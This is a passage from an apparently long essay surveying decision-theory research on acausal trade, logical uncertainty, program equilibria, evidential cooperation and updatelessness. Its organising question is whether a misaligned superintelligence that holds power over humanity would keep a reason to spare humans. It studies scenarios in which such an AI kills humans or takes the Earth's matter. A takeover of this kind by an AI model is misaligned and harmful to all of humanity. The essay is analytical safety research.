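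Others thought that Omega's offer had no clear meaning. If the digit is odd, anyone who checks it will find that it is odd, so there may be no fact about what an agent would do after finding it even. Logic alone can't settle the question, because a false premise implies every conclusion, including both "the agent pays" and "the agent refuses". One proposal was that Omega should accept whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. If the agent's program tells it to pay on an even digit, a few lines of reasoning from the program show that it would pay. Proving that it would refuse requires first calculating a million digits to show that the digit is odd, and then using the contradiction with the premise that it is even.

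Slepnev welcomed this idea, which also suggests that the argument should apply only to facts that are harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. A claim like 1 = 1 is so easy to prove that no agent would ever have been unsure of it, so none would have had a reason to make a deal that depended on it.

How Omega picks the digit matters too. If Omega looks for even digits and then asks for money, it can take $100 from a willing payer as often as it likes. If it picks digits at random, a payer who meets Omega a thousand times will lose $100 about 500 times and win $10,000 the other 500, gaining about $4.95 million overall. This payer need not care about impossible worlds, because the same policy actually wins in other rounds. But Nesov's game happens only once, and a deal about human survival might also depend on a single fact. Between 2024 and 2025, for example, people discussed insurance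 that would depend on how hard it is to align an AI.

### How thinking removes uncertainty

An AI that doesn't follow a logical prior has a reason to pay only while it is uncertain about the mathematical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues proved several results about how long such uncertainty can last. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, and a reasoner who gives the statement a 50% chance must buy or sell shares at 50 cents. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount of money. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to plan each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

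The price of every statement must eventually settle, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time. The price of a provable statement also can't stay at 90 cents, because once the proof appeared, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 10 cents on each, without limit. So the probability of every provable statement approaches 1, and that of every disprovable statement approaches 0. For an AI that updates, enough thought will therefore remove a reason based on a digit of pi, much as looking at a coin would remove a reason based on how it landed.

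A logical inductor can often become confident in a mathematical claim before it has a proof. For example, a program might always print 0, 1 or 2 but take much longer to run on each new input. Even if nobody can prove the general rule, the inductor eventually learns the pattern and becomes confident about new cases long before it could run them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. An AI could likewise become confident, well before proving it, that a reward isn't coming.

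These theorems describe what happens in the long run and give very little idea of how long that takes. The algorithm is also impractical, and it doesn't choose which questions to work on. An updating AI would calculate a particular digit if knowing it was worth the computation, unless it expected a predictor to withhold the reward if it did.

### What a superintelligence might never settle

A reason based on mathematics could also survive learning if even a superintelligence couldn't work out the answer. The millionth digit of pi wouldn't work, since people have already calculated trillions of digits. Qiaochu Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) opens with the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰. Computing it by any known method would take an impossible number of steps, although a superintelligence might find a shortcut.

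Garrabrant and colleagues use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. Its value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and its value at (4, 4) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Unless there is a shortcut for computing such a digit, an AI would always have to put the chance that it is even at about 50%.

A payer would have the same difficulty, because someone who promises to reward the AI if the digit is odd has to find out whether it is odd. If a superintelligence can't compute the digit, the descendants of humans in another history can't either, unless they have far more computing power than the AI does. A payer needs a fact that it can discover and the AI can't, or one that both will discover but that the AI agrees in advance not to act on.

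Some statements can't be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms. A logical inductor never becomes certain about these, and the simpler the statement, the further its probability must stay from 0 and 1. The probabilities the inductor assigns must still be consistent with each other. Suppose it can prove that at least one of two such statements is true, but prices them at 20 and 30 cents. A trader could buy one share of each for 50 cents, and together the shares would be certain to be worth at least $1.

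A reason that depended on one of these statements might never expire, but it is hard to see how a payment could depend on one. If a computer could simulate the universe, running the simulation to a given date would in principle show whether a payment had arrived by then. Only an open-ended claim, such as the claim that nobody will ever pay, could stay undecidable. The AI might never be able to rule out a payer, but the remaining probability could be far too small to justify giving anything up.

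The choices of other powerful reasoners are more promising. An AI can predict a much weaker agent by simulating it, but two equally powerful agents can't simulate each other, because each would have to simulate the other's simulation of itself, and so on without end. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar puzzle, a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents and sell otherwise, so a logical inductor's price for such statements settles close to 50 cents. The probability it assigns to an equally powerful partner cooperating might also stay away from 0 and 1.

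Such a partner only has to make its own choice, whereas someone who made a promise about a distant digit would have to do an impossible calculation before keeping it. The AI could still learn a good deal about the partner, such as how often agents of that kind cooperate, and might find that they do so too rarely to make sparing humans worthwhile. The partner would also have to be about as capable as the AI, so it couldn't be present-day humans. It would more likely be another superintelligence that cared about humans or had made a deal with someone who did.

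## 2017 to 2024: how distant agents could cooperate by prediction or correlation

Two equally powerful superintelligences can't fully simulate each other, so each needs another reason to expect help in return for helping. Researchers have studied two possibilities. An agent might predict its partners well enough to help only those that help it, or two agents might reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Learning can remove an AI's reason to spare humans in both cases, but the discoveries that would remove it are different.

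### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study prediction with a simple game. Two players can each take $1 or give the other player $3, and each cares only about their own money. Whatever the other player does, taking the dollar leaves a player $1 richer, so both take it, even though each would get $3 if both gave. In another version, each player writes a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's code first. In *49*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, Filan (2026) discusses this version with Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several papers on it.

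Since the 1980s, several authors have found the same solution. A program cooperates, meaning that it gives the $3, if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise takes the dollar. If both players submit this program, each gets $3. A player who switches to another program gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

The two programs would fail to match if one had an extra space in its code or had the same rule written in a different order. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but civilizations that have never been in contact can't.

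A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes one that cooperates without simulating the other program with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and makes the same choice. If ε were zero, two such programs would simulate each other forever and neither would choose.

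Suppose ε is 10% and both players submit this program. The first program has a 10% chance of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the second program, which has the same 10% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise simulates the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 10% chance of being the last, so the average chain is ten programs long, and fewer than one chain in a hundred is longer than 50. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it simulated, so both players get $3 every time.

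A program that always takes the dollar does much worse. It gets its own $1 and a 10% chance of $3, for an average of $1.30. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability q expects

(1 − q) + 3(0.1 + 0.9q) = 1.3 + 1.7q

dollars, which is highest when it always cooperates. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

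Programs can also cooperate by proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that anyone who can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore does have a proof, which both programs find. A program of this kind can also cooperate with one that uses simulation.

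With more than two players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call a "hydra of simulations". In a three-player game, each program may have to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 10%, that is 1.8, and one simulation leads to an average of more than 350 at the tenth step.

### Prediction across the universe

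An AI could know its partner's program completely and still have a reason to spare humans, because the partner would reward it only if it spared them. This differs from the case of the digit of pi, where the AI learns whether it will get anything by working out the digit.

The partner's cooperation has to depend on what the other program does. Oesterheld's program cooperates with partners that always cooperate, but a more selfish program would take the dollar and still collect the $3. Similarly, distant agents that rewarded every AI regardless of what it did would give an AI no reason to spare anyone.

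An organization on Earth could publish the code of an AI system it uses, so that others could run it or reason about it. Filan and Oesterheld consider this a fairly literal application of program games, and give the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide its donations. An AI can't download code from another galaxy, so it has to guess which programs exist there, and its partners have to guess which program it is running.

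Learning can undermine this reason to spare humans. In the earlier example of T and S, helping was worthwhile when the chance of a suitable partner was one in five, but not when it was one in twenty. An AI that studies how civilizations develop might likewise conclude that too few distant agents have a suitable conditional program, and would then stop sparing humans.

The partners' ignorance is also a problem. A partner that knows only roughly what AIs of this kind are like can base its reward on how they typically behave, but not on what this one does. The AI could then spare or kill humans without changing the reward, unless it took its own choice as evidence of how similar AIs choose.

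### Similar minds in a large universe

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, built a theory on that kind of evidence. The theory, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, starts from a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to each other. Anyone who answers C gives each of the others $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. If all answer C they get $38 each, and if all answer D they get $5 each. But whatever the others choose, each person gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C.

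According to the letter, the organizer picked the twenty because they think alike about problems like this one. Someone who chooses C should then expect many of the others to choose C for the same reasons. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. It doesn't require the participants to influence one another. An evidential reasoner can use it, but a causal reasoner will still answer D.

Oesterheld thinks that people on Earth are rarely similar enough for this to matter, and usually have better evidence about what others will do. The argument becomes more important if the universe contains a vast number of agents who can never meet. Several theories in physics suggest that it does. Space may be infinite, inflation may have produced many separate regions, or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may be right. Space looks almost flat as far as astronomers can see, which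 fits an infinite universe but also a very large finite one. Oesterheld argues that even a 50% chance of other civilizations would be enough for most purposes, because an agent's choice matters much more if they exist.

With so many agents, even weak correlations can matter. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more of them to do so. This differs from betting on a tiny chance of a huge prize. Oesterheld compares it to a box of a million balls, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue. Any single ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly holds many blue ones. The comparison fails if either all the correlations matter or none do, for instance because evidential reasoning might be a mistake.

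An AI's cooperation might also make some agents less likely to cooperate, but this effect has a limit. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Oesterheld shows that positive correlations can add up to an enormous total in a large group, but negative ones can't.

If an infinite universe contains infinitely many agents who each gain $1, the total gain is infinite, and it would be no larger if they each gained $2. An AI that only adds up totals would have no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. It would need another way to compare them, such as looking at ever larger regions of space. Defenders of the theory reply that anyone who cares about the whole of an infinite universe has this problem, whether or not they cooperate with distant agents.

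### When correlation is strong enough

Suppose two agents can each give up c to provide the other with b. Write P(C|C) for the chance that the other agent cooperates if this one does, and P(C|D) for the chance that it cooperates if this one refuses. Cooperating has an expected value of P(C|C)b, and refusing has an expected value of P(C|D)b + c. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates if

[P(C|C) − P(C|D)]b > c.

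In the game with $3 and $1, suppose the other player is 80% likely to make the same choice. Cooperating is worth $2.40 on average, and refusing is worth $1.60. The difference in brackets is 0.6, so cooperating is better when b is more than 5/3 of c. If the other player is only 55% likely to make the same choice, the difference is 0.1, and b has to be more than ten times c.

A high chance that the other agent will cooperate is not enough to give the AI a reason to cooperate. If a partner cooperates 99% of the time when the AI does and 98% of the time when it doesn't, the AI has almost no reason to cooperate, because the two probabilities differ by only 0.01.

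In a large universe, cooperation is complicated by the fact that an AI's choices also correlate with those of agents that share its goal. If the AI helps others, that is evidence that those agents will also help others instead of working for the shared goal. Suppose there are a million distant agents, of which 10,000 share the AI's goal. Each can produce either 1 unit for its own goal or 3 units spread evenly over all the agents' goals, of which 0.03 go to the AI's goal.

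Now suppose that the AI's choice makes the same choice 0.2 percentage points more likely for each agent that shares its goal, and 0.1 points more likely for each of the others. If the AI works for its own goal, it can expect about 20 more agents with that goal to do the same, and the goal gains 21 units. If it helps everyone, it can expect about 20 more agents with its goal and 990 more of the others to do the same. Together with the AI, they produce about 30 units for its goal, so the AI should help everyone.

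If the shift for agents with other goals were only 0.05 points, helping would yield about 15 units and the AI should pursue its own goals instead. Halving both shifts would not change its decision. The decision depends on how closely the AI correlates with agents that have different goals, relative to agents that share its goals. Supporters of the theory disagree about this ratio, which matters a great deal for humans because the agents most like a misaligned AI are probably other misaligned AIs, while those that would reward it for sparing humans have different goals and perhaps a different way of thinking.

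### What learning does to a correlation

Oesterheld continues Hofstadter's game with a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the players. A player hands in a card marked C, and the postal worker returns it and says that 18 of the other 19 will answer D. The player's own choice now gives no further evidence about the others' choices, so P(C|C) equals P(C|D) and the reason to cooperate is gone.

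The difference is also zero if the postal worker says that all 19 others have answered C, so the player can gain $5 by switching to D. An AI that relied on correlation would therefore stop sparing humans if it learned for certain that its distant partners were cooperating. An AI dealing with a conditional program, however, would still have a reason to spare humans after learning that its partner would reward it for doing so.

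Partial knowledge also weakens the reason. Suppose an AI doesn't know what share of AIs like it cooperate, and starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Its own choice is its only example, so it should expect another such AI to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates and 1/3 if it refuses, a difference of 1/3. After it has seen the choices of n others, the difference falls to 1/(n + 3). If b is ten times c, seven observations remove the reason, whatever those seven AIs chose.

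A superintelligence couldn't observe agents so far away that their light can't reach it, but it could simulate how life, civilizations and their AIs tend to develop. It could probably predict the choices of much weaker agents, such as civilizations at humanity's present stage, and so would have no evidential reason to cooperate with them. It could learn about its equals by testing smaller versions of such minds or reasoning about their designs, and each result would be the kind of observation that shrinks the difference.

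An evidential reasoner can foresee this and has a motive to avoid learning what distant agents choose. As Oesterheld puts it, "lack of knowledge is evidential power". But this ignorance would be awkward to maintain, because the AI has to know what distant agents want in order to help them, and it would find this out by studying how they arise and think. It would have to learn about their values without learning too much about their choices.

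The AI might also be better off not knowing its own position. Agents cooperating by correlation can each help one agent and receive help from another. In another of Oesterheld's games, players stand in a long line, and each can take $2 or give $5 to the next player. If they don't know their places, each can reason that the player before them probably thinks the same way, so they all give. If they know their places, the first player takes the $2 because there is nobody before them to give them anything. The second player foresees this and also takes the $2, as does every player after that.

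Oesterheld imagines a civilization that meets a much weaker one and could easily destroy it for its resources. This comes close to the situation of an AI that has power over humans. The stronger civilization has a reason to spare the weaker one as long as it might itself be at the mercy of someone stronger. It would lose that reason if it learned that it was the most powerful civilization anywhere. An AI could hardly establish this about the whole universe, but it might become confident that nobody stronger would ever reach it.

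Oesterheld's remedy is for the AI to be updateless or to commit itself before making any of these discoveries. Otherwise, it must stay ignorant of the relevant facts for as long as it has power over the humans.

### Bargaining without meeting

Oesterheld argues that distant agents who decide to cooperate should all pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, each in its own part of the universe. If each favored its own goal, they would miss some opportunities for everyone to gain. The weights should give each participant a similar benefit, since an agent that expected to lose would stay out. For example, a millionaire has no reason to join a beggar in a scheme that counts their wishes equally, because the millionaire would lose half a fortune and gain almost nothing.

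The right weights can also change as agents learn. In another example, one agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. They will soon control a machine that makes only one flavor, but they don't know which. Each will be able to take one cake or send 1.2 cakes to the other. If they agree in advance to give all the cake to whoever likes the flavor more, each expects a value of 2.2, compared with 1.5 if they keep their own. If the machine then makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing, but would have gotten a value of 1 without the agreement. An AI could find itself in the same position if it discovered that its part of the universe was unusually good for making paperclips.

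Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, developed a formal model of the bargain. Agents have different types, which describe their values and circumstances, and each agent has beliefs about how common the other types are. A compromise benefits an agent only if

(chance of other types) × (gain from their help) ≥ (chance of its own type) × (loss when its own type compromises).

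If three quarters of distant agents share an AI's goal and a quarter have another, trade serves the AI's goal only when the help from each agent in that quarter is worth more than three times what each agent with the AI's goal gives up. An AI that is sure all other agents share its goal has nobody to trade with.

In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two types and each additional unit of resources is worth less than the one before, so that value grows with the square root of resources. If p is an agent's belief that another agent has the other goal, and each agent devotes a share x of its resources to that goal, it expects

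(1 − p)√(1 − x) + p√x

from an average agent. This is highest when x = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). If p is 1/2, each devotes half its resources to the other goal and gains 41% from the deal. If p is 1/4, the share is 10% and the gain about 5%. If p is 1%, the share is about 0.01% and there is hardly any gain. It falls so quickly because the agents expect fewer partners and each partner also gives less. The decline is slower if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

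Treutlein suggests that agents might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. But Treutlein also proves that any outcome that leaves everyone better off than acting alone can be an equilibrium for evidential reasoners, provided they hold suitable beliefs about each other. The model doesn't show how agents who never communicate would come to hold the same beliefs.

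The size of everyone's gains also depends on what "acting alone" means, which is unclear for agents who never negotiate. Some agents may do better by leaving the large compromise and making a smaller one among themselves. Two types can cooperate in a way that leaves a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Humans could lose from such a deal if two kinds of AI had a use for the matter that humans live on and neither cared about humans.

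Some supporters hope agents can avoid these problems by making one very general choice, to benefit whoever else cooperates, and leaving the details to later research. Little of that research has been done. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, did some of the early work, but its *Overview* says the subject is not currently a priority.

### Norms in place of deals

Other writers expect distant agents to arrive at shared norms, and expect these to matter more than trades between pairs. An agent that tried to please one possible partner would have to work out what that partner wanted, and would get nothing if the partner didn't exist. It could do better by following rules that many agents would support. It wouldn't have to simulate them, because it could write out an argument for a rule and check that agents considering the same argument would accept it. Proofs like the one based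 on Löb's theorem show that agents can reason about each other without the reasoning going on forever.

Many kinds of agent might support a rule against crossing a boundary without the consent of those inside, because boundaries exist at many scales, such as cell membranes, people's skins and homes, and countries' borders. An AI that followed this rule wouldn't take the Earth apart while people were living on it. Because the rule doesn't depend on any single partner, the AI would still have a reason to follow it after learning that a particular civilization didn't exist.

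The AI still needs a reason to comply with these norms. Most agents would like others to respect their boundaries, but an AI that feels secure may not need that protection. Humans know these norms and often break them, and the argument's supporters don't expect AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. If the AI follows them only for distant rewards, those rewards have to be large enough, as in a trade.

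### The share for human survival

Suppose that 99% of agents have goals that don't include humans and 1% want humans spared, and that everyone knows this. With square-root returns as before, the Nash bargaining solution gives the minority's goal about 0.7% of everyone's resources if each side counts as one bargainer. If each side instead counts in proportion to its numbers, the share falls to about 0.03%. If an AI controlled many galaxies, either share would be far more than one planet.

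An AI that values each additional unit of what it wants as much as the last would be harder to satisfy. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with 100 tons of steel in a separate universe. Neither can gain from a deal, because each ton of steel that one uses for the other brings only one ton in return. Sparing humans is a better subject for trade, because an AI that has humans in its power may be able to keep them alive with very few resources, and nobody else can do it. If a distant civilization cared enough about those people to make ten tons of paperclips for each ton the AI gave up, even an AI with the queen's values would accept.

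That civilization would have to care about these particular people, though, not just people in general. An agent that wanted as many happy lives as possible might prefer the AI to use the Earth's matter to simulate many more people. The humans on Earth would then die even though the compromise gave human-friendly values their full share. They are more likely to survive if many of the agents object to killing as such. Oesterheld thinks very different value systems probably agree more in disliking extinction, war and premature death than they do about what to build.

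Human-friendly agents also need resources to offer. If misaligned AIs had taken over everywhere, nobody could offer them anything in return for human survival, and the AIs would gain nothing by including it in their compromise. Oesterheld wondered whether they might still give some weight to the civilizations that had once held all the power, but he called this an intuition and had no argument for it.

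## 2019 to 2024: the costs of choosing without using what one has learned

Oesterheld suggested that an AI could protect its reason to cooperate from later discoveries by being updateless, and people discussing acausal trade often assumed that any superintelligence would be updateless. From 2019, several researchers, including some who had helped develop updateless theories, argued that this was too hopeful, because an updateless AI gives up some of the benefits of learning and a group of such AIs might do each other great harm.

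### Racing to commit

Two drivers speed toward each other in a game of Chicken. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other loses nothing. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so an opponent who sees this has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that powerful AIs might race to make binding commitments. An AI that chooses only by expected consequences will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to threats it believes. Each AI therefore wants to commit before it learns that the other has done so, regardless of which commits first in time. An AI can lose its advantage merely by thinking about a distant agent, because if it works out that the agent has committed itself, it is in the same position as a driver in a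 game of chicken who sees the other driver throw out the steering wheel.

Suppose an AI expects that if it waits, the other side will commit and it will have to swerve, losing 1. If it commits now, it loses 10 if the other side also commits before either knows about the other, and nothing otherwise. Committing now is the better bet as long as the chance of both committing this way is below 10%. If both sides put the chance at 5%, both commit and both lose 10.

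Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it can cause the same kind of crash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses a different formula for a fair split. When they meet many years later, they can't avoid a war.

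A trade over human lives could fail in a similar way. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of value by sparing humans, and a distant civilization gains 10. Both would be better off if the civilization gave the AI anything between 1 and 10 units in return. But if the AI has committed itself to accept no less than 8, and the civilization to give no more than 3, there is no deal and the humans die.

Kokotajlo answered the objection that a superintelligence would foresee this by arguing that an AI is under pressure to commit early, before it has had time to become wise. Kokotajlo added that an AI able to change its own code could bind itself far more firmly than a person can. Kokotajlo had once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that the resolution was not that binding.

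*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an AI has little need to hurry, because it can take its time over a commitment as long as it doesn't look at anyone else's first. It can also choose commitments that do limited damage if they clash. In the essay's example, two sides each claim 51% of a pie and commit to destroying some of the other's share if their claims overlap, which leaves each with 47%. By the same rule, claims of 60% would leave each with 20%.

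A few days later, the essay's author noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An AI might do better to yield to opponents who had committed themselves without knowing that it would yield. Stubborn opponents would then win after all, and the race could start again.

### Which information to use

Critics of updatelessness see commitment races as one case of a wider trade-off between using what an agent has learned and ignoring it. An AI that works out the trillionth digit of pi can use it to answer questions and solve other problems. But if the digit influences everything the AI does, the AI will refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging that depends on that digit.

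If the AI knew exactly which situations lay ahead, it could use the digit when a quiz show host asked for it and ignore it when Omega asked for money. In practice it doesn't know what it will face, and it has to make the same choice about every other fact it might learn. It can't learn everything and then decide what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, other agents can exploit it just as they would an updating agent. If the decision doesn't depend on what it has learned, the AI is only following its prior.

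There are many rules between always updating and never updating. For example, an AI could act on the results of its calculations but not on its observations. Some people favor this rule because it never discourages clear thinking. An AI that followed it would pay Omega after a physical coin landed the wrong way, but not if Omega had used a digit of pi instead and the AI had worked out that digit. Under this rule, a reason to spare humans could survive learning if it depended on a physical event, but not if it depended on a mathematical fact that the AI could work out.

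Two AIs with different rules might each ignore things that the other acts on, which would make trade between them harder. One critic thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same rule and be able to trade with every kind of mind, including humans.

Defenders answered that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Knowledge could hurt it only if someone punished it for knowing, which would normally leave the punisher worse off too.

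The critics accepted this account of updatelessness, but said that the AI must still decide from its prior which facts should change its behavior. AIs with different priors will decide differently, and greater intelligence may not help, because smarter AIs will be better at getting more than their share as well as at finding fair deals. Similarly, as an AI becomes smarter, it becomes harder for it to beat a copy of itself at Go, though not to take apart the solar system.

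So an updateless AI can keep learning, whereas an AI relying on correlation might have to stay ignorant. But the defenders' answer gives no reason to expect distant AIs to have priors similar enough for trade.

It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better over time. An AI that always goes straight in Chicken beats agents that yield, but crashes when the other agent also goes straight. An AI that responds to what it sees avoids crashes, but may lose most of its resources to agents that refuse to yield.

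### If a digit of pi had been different

An updateless AI has to consider what would have happened if things had turned out otherwise. For a quantum coin, this question has a clear meaning, because one could in principle start from the other outcome and use the laws of physics to calculate what follows.

A digit of pi is different, because any correct calculation gives its actual value. Whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true if the second digit of pi were 9 depends on which parts of mathematics one keeps fixed while changing the digit, and nothing determines which parts those should be. The proposals from 2009 to 2016, such as altering the agent's program or looking for the shortest proof, each give an answer, but their answers may differ.

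A reasoner also can't learn from experience what would have followed from a false statement. It gets better at predicting mathematical results because it can check its predictions against proofs and calculations, but it has nothing to check predictions of this kind against. Two superintelligences could therefore agree about every theorem and still disagree about what would have happened if a digit had been different.

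The same problem affects cooperation by correlation. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of value by helping a distant partner and gains 10 if the partner helps it. The AI thinks its help would make the partner's help 5 percentage points more likely, an expected gain of only half a unit, so it doesn't help. The partner would have estimated 50 points. Since the AI never helps, neither estimate is tested.

An AI could sometimes cooperate at random to see what happened, but random choices can disrupt cooperation that is working. If the partner is too far away to observe, the AI wouldn't see the result.

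### Bad priors that last

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week to someone willing to keep paying. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying forever, because the prior still gives each side a 50% chance. Demski expects that many people who would gladly pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, and perhaps sooner if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

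Demski also imagines a prior with a 50% chance of a world ruled by lizards who reward agents for updating. Like Omega's rival No-mega, the lizards would make an updateless agent on Earth refuse to pay Omega if they offered more than the $4,950 that Omega's game is worth on average. Even if the prior gave the lizards only a 1% chance, a reward of about $490,000 would be enough.

An agent could avoid this by starting with a prior that leaves out such worlds. But to learn about an unfamiliar world, it has to start with a broad range of possibilities, including many strange ones, which an updateless AI never discards.

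One remedy is for the AI to act on everything it has learned, but only after a delay. Suppose it always decides using what it knew at half its current age. If it learns in its tenth year that nobody will reward it for sparing humans, it will keep sparing them until its twentieth, so the rule would protect humans only temporarily. Demski offers this kind of rule mainly to show what updatelessness lacks, and doesn't fully endorse it.

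### Open-minded updatelessness

A more basic problem is that an AI that commits itself early may never have thought of some important possibilities. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with another game of Chicken. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict what she will do. A normal opponent goes straight only if it predicts that she will swerve. If Alice resolves never to swerve, a normal opponent will swerve, and she loses nothing.

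A crazy opponent goes straight no matter what Alice does. Suppose she gives such an opponent a prior probability of p. If she never swerves, she loses 10p on average, since she loses 10 in a crash. If she swerves whenever the opponent goes straight, she loses 1. She should therefore be willing to swerve if p is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents and has resolved never to swerve. The possibility occurs to her only after she sees her opponent go straight. A closed-minded Alice keeps to her plan, while an open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have put on crazy opponents at the start, had she thought of them. If that prior is 50%, she would have lost 5 on average by never swerving, so she swerves.

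She adds a possibility that was missing from her prior, but unlike in ordinary updating, she doesn't use her opponent's move as evidence about which kind of opponent she has met.

A normal opponent can exploit her by going straight on purpose. This makes her think of crazy opponents, so she swerves and loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from its revised prior. They think it should follow the policy and accept the risk of exploitation.

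An open-minded AI would keep sparing humans after learning that a particular trading partner who would have rewarded it for doing so didn't exist, if its original policy called for that. It might change its mind after thinking of a new kind of trading partner, or of someone who would reward it for killing humans. Macé and colleagues leave open how an AI should treat new mathematical knowledge.

Demski made a more specific proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). Suppose humans value either puppies or rainbows, and an AI gives each possibility a 50% chance. It will find out which they value within seconds of being switched on. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

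A problem arises if humans also care about what the AI would have done in the other case. Always making rainbows then has a 50% chance of being worth 200, for an average of 100. Making whichever humans value is worth 100 in one case and 90 in the other, for an average of 95. An updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after seeing that humans love puppies.

Under Demski's proposal, the AI acts as if the two possibilities were bargaining with each other. If they can't agree, the AI updates as usual, so neither has to accept less than it would get from an updating AI. In this example, no deal is better for both than updating, so the AI makes what humans actually value.

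This would solve the puppy problem but might also remove the protection for humans. In the 2024 essay, Demski pointed out that the side that pays in counterfactual mugging gets nothing back, so it has no reason to agree to the deal. The same objection applies to a world in which nobody rewards the AI for sparing humans. If the AI treated that world as a separate party to the bargain, it would spare humans there only if that world gained something else in return.

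### Caring only about the real world

An AI might also not care about worlds that it knows aren't real. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* describes an updateless agent as paying a tax to such worlds. In the paper's variant of counterfactual mugging, the agent has to turn down $10 after tails, rather than pay money as in the standard version. Someone who already knows that the coin landed tails when they hear about the offer seems to do best by taking the $10.

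The essay accepts that a powerful agent would want to stop updating for the sake of its future decisions, but not that it has reason to undo what it has already learned. In a discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, its author took a similar view, writing "I simply don't care about counterfactual worlds". On this view, an agent's earlier self might have wanted to make a binding promise, but if it never did, the agent has no promise to keep.

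That essay also drew on the philosopher Brian Hedden's view that a person's selves at different times are like different people. Two people can each act sensibly and still produce a result that is bad for both, and Hedden thinks the same can be true of one person on Monday and Tuesday.

The usual answer appeals to consistency over time. Agents that update have an incentive to make themselves updateless, and a decision theory that recommends its own replacement seems defective. Dai argued in the same discussion that most agents will eventually descend from ones that made this change. Someone who adopts today's beliefs as a permanent prior could also ask why they shouldn't use the beliefs they held at 15, since they would have made the same resolution then if they had heard the argument. The essay's author replied that, from the person's present point of view, it was not a mistake to have made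 no such resolution at 15.

Demski defends consistency differently in *Coherent care*, arguing that the parts of an agent normally serve shared purposes, as an animal's heart and teeth do, and that its decisions at different times shouldn't work against each other. But Demski admits that updateless decision theory gives no recommendations without a prior, and that it is unclear which mathematical truths the prior should contain.

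Researchers have made some progress in showing that updateless agents would want to remain as they are. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove basic results of this kind for several versions of the theory. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which tries to weaken the assumptions, their theorem requires an agent that knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent would already know every digit of pi, so the theorem doesn't cover deals that depend on unsolved mathematics.

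*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) says that Dai was no longer sure UDT was "even on the right track". Most of the problems listed there were still wide open, including commitment races and the meaning of mathematical counterfactuals.

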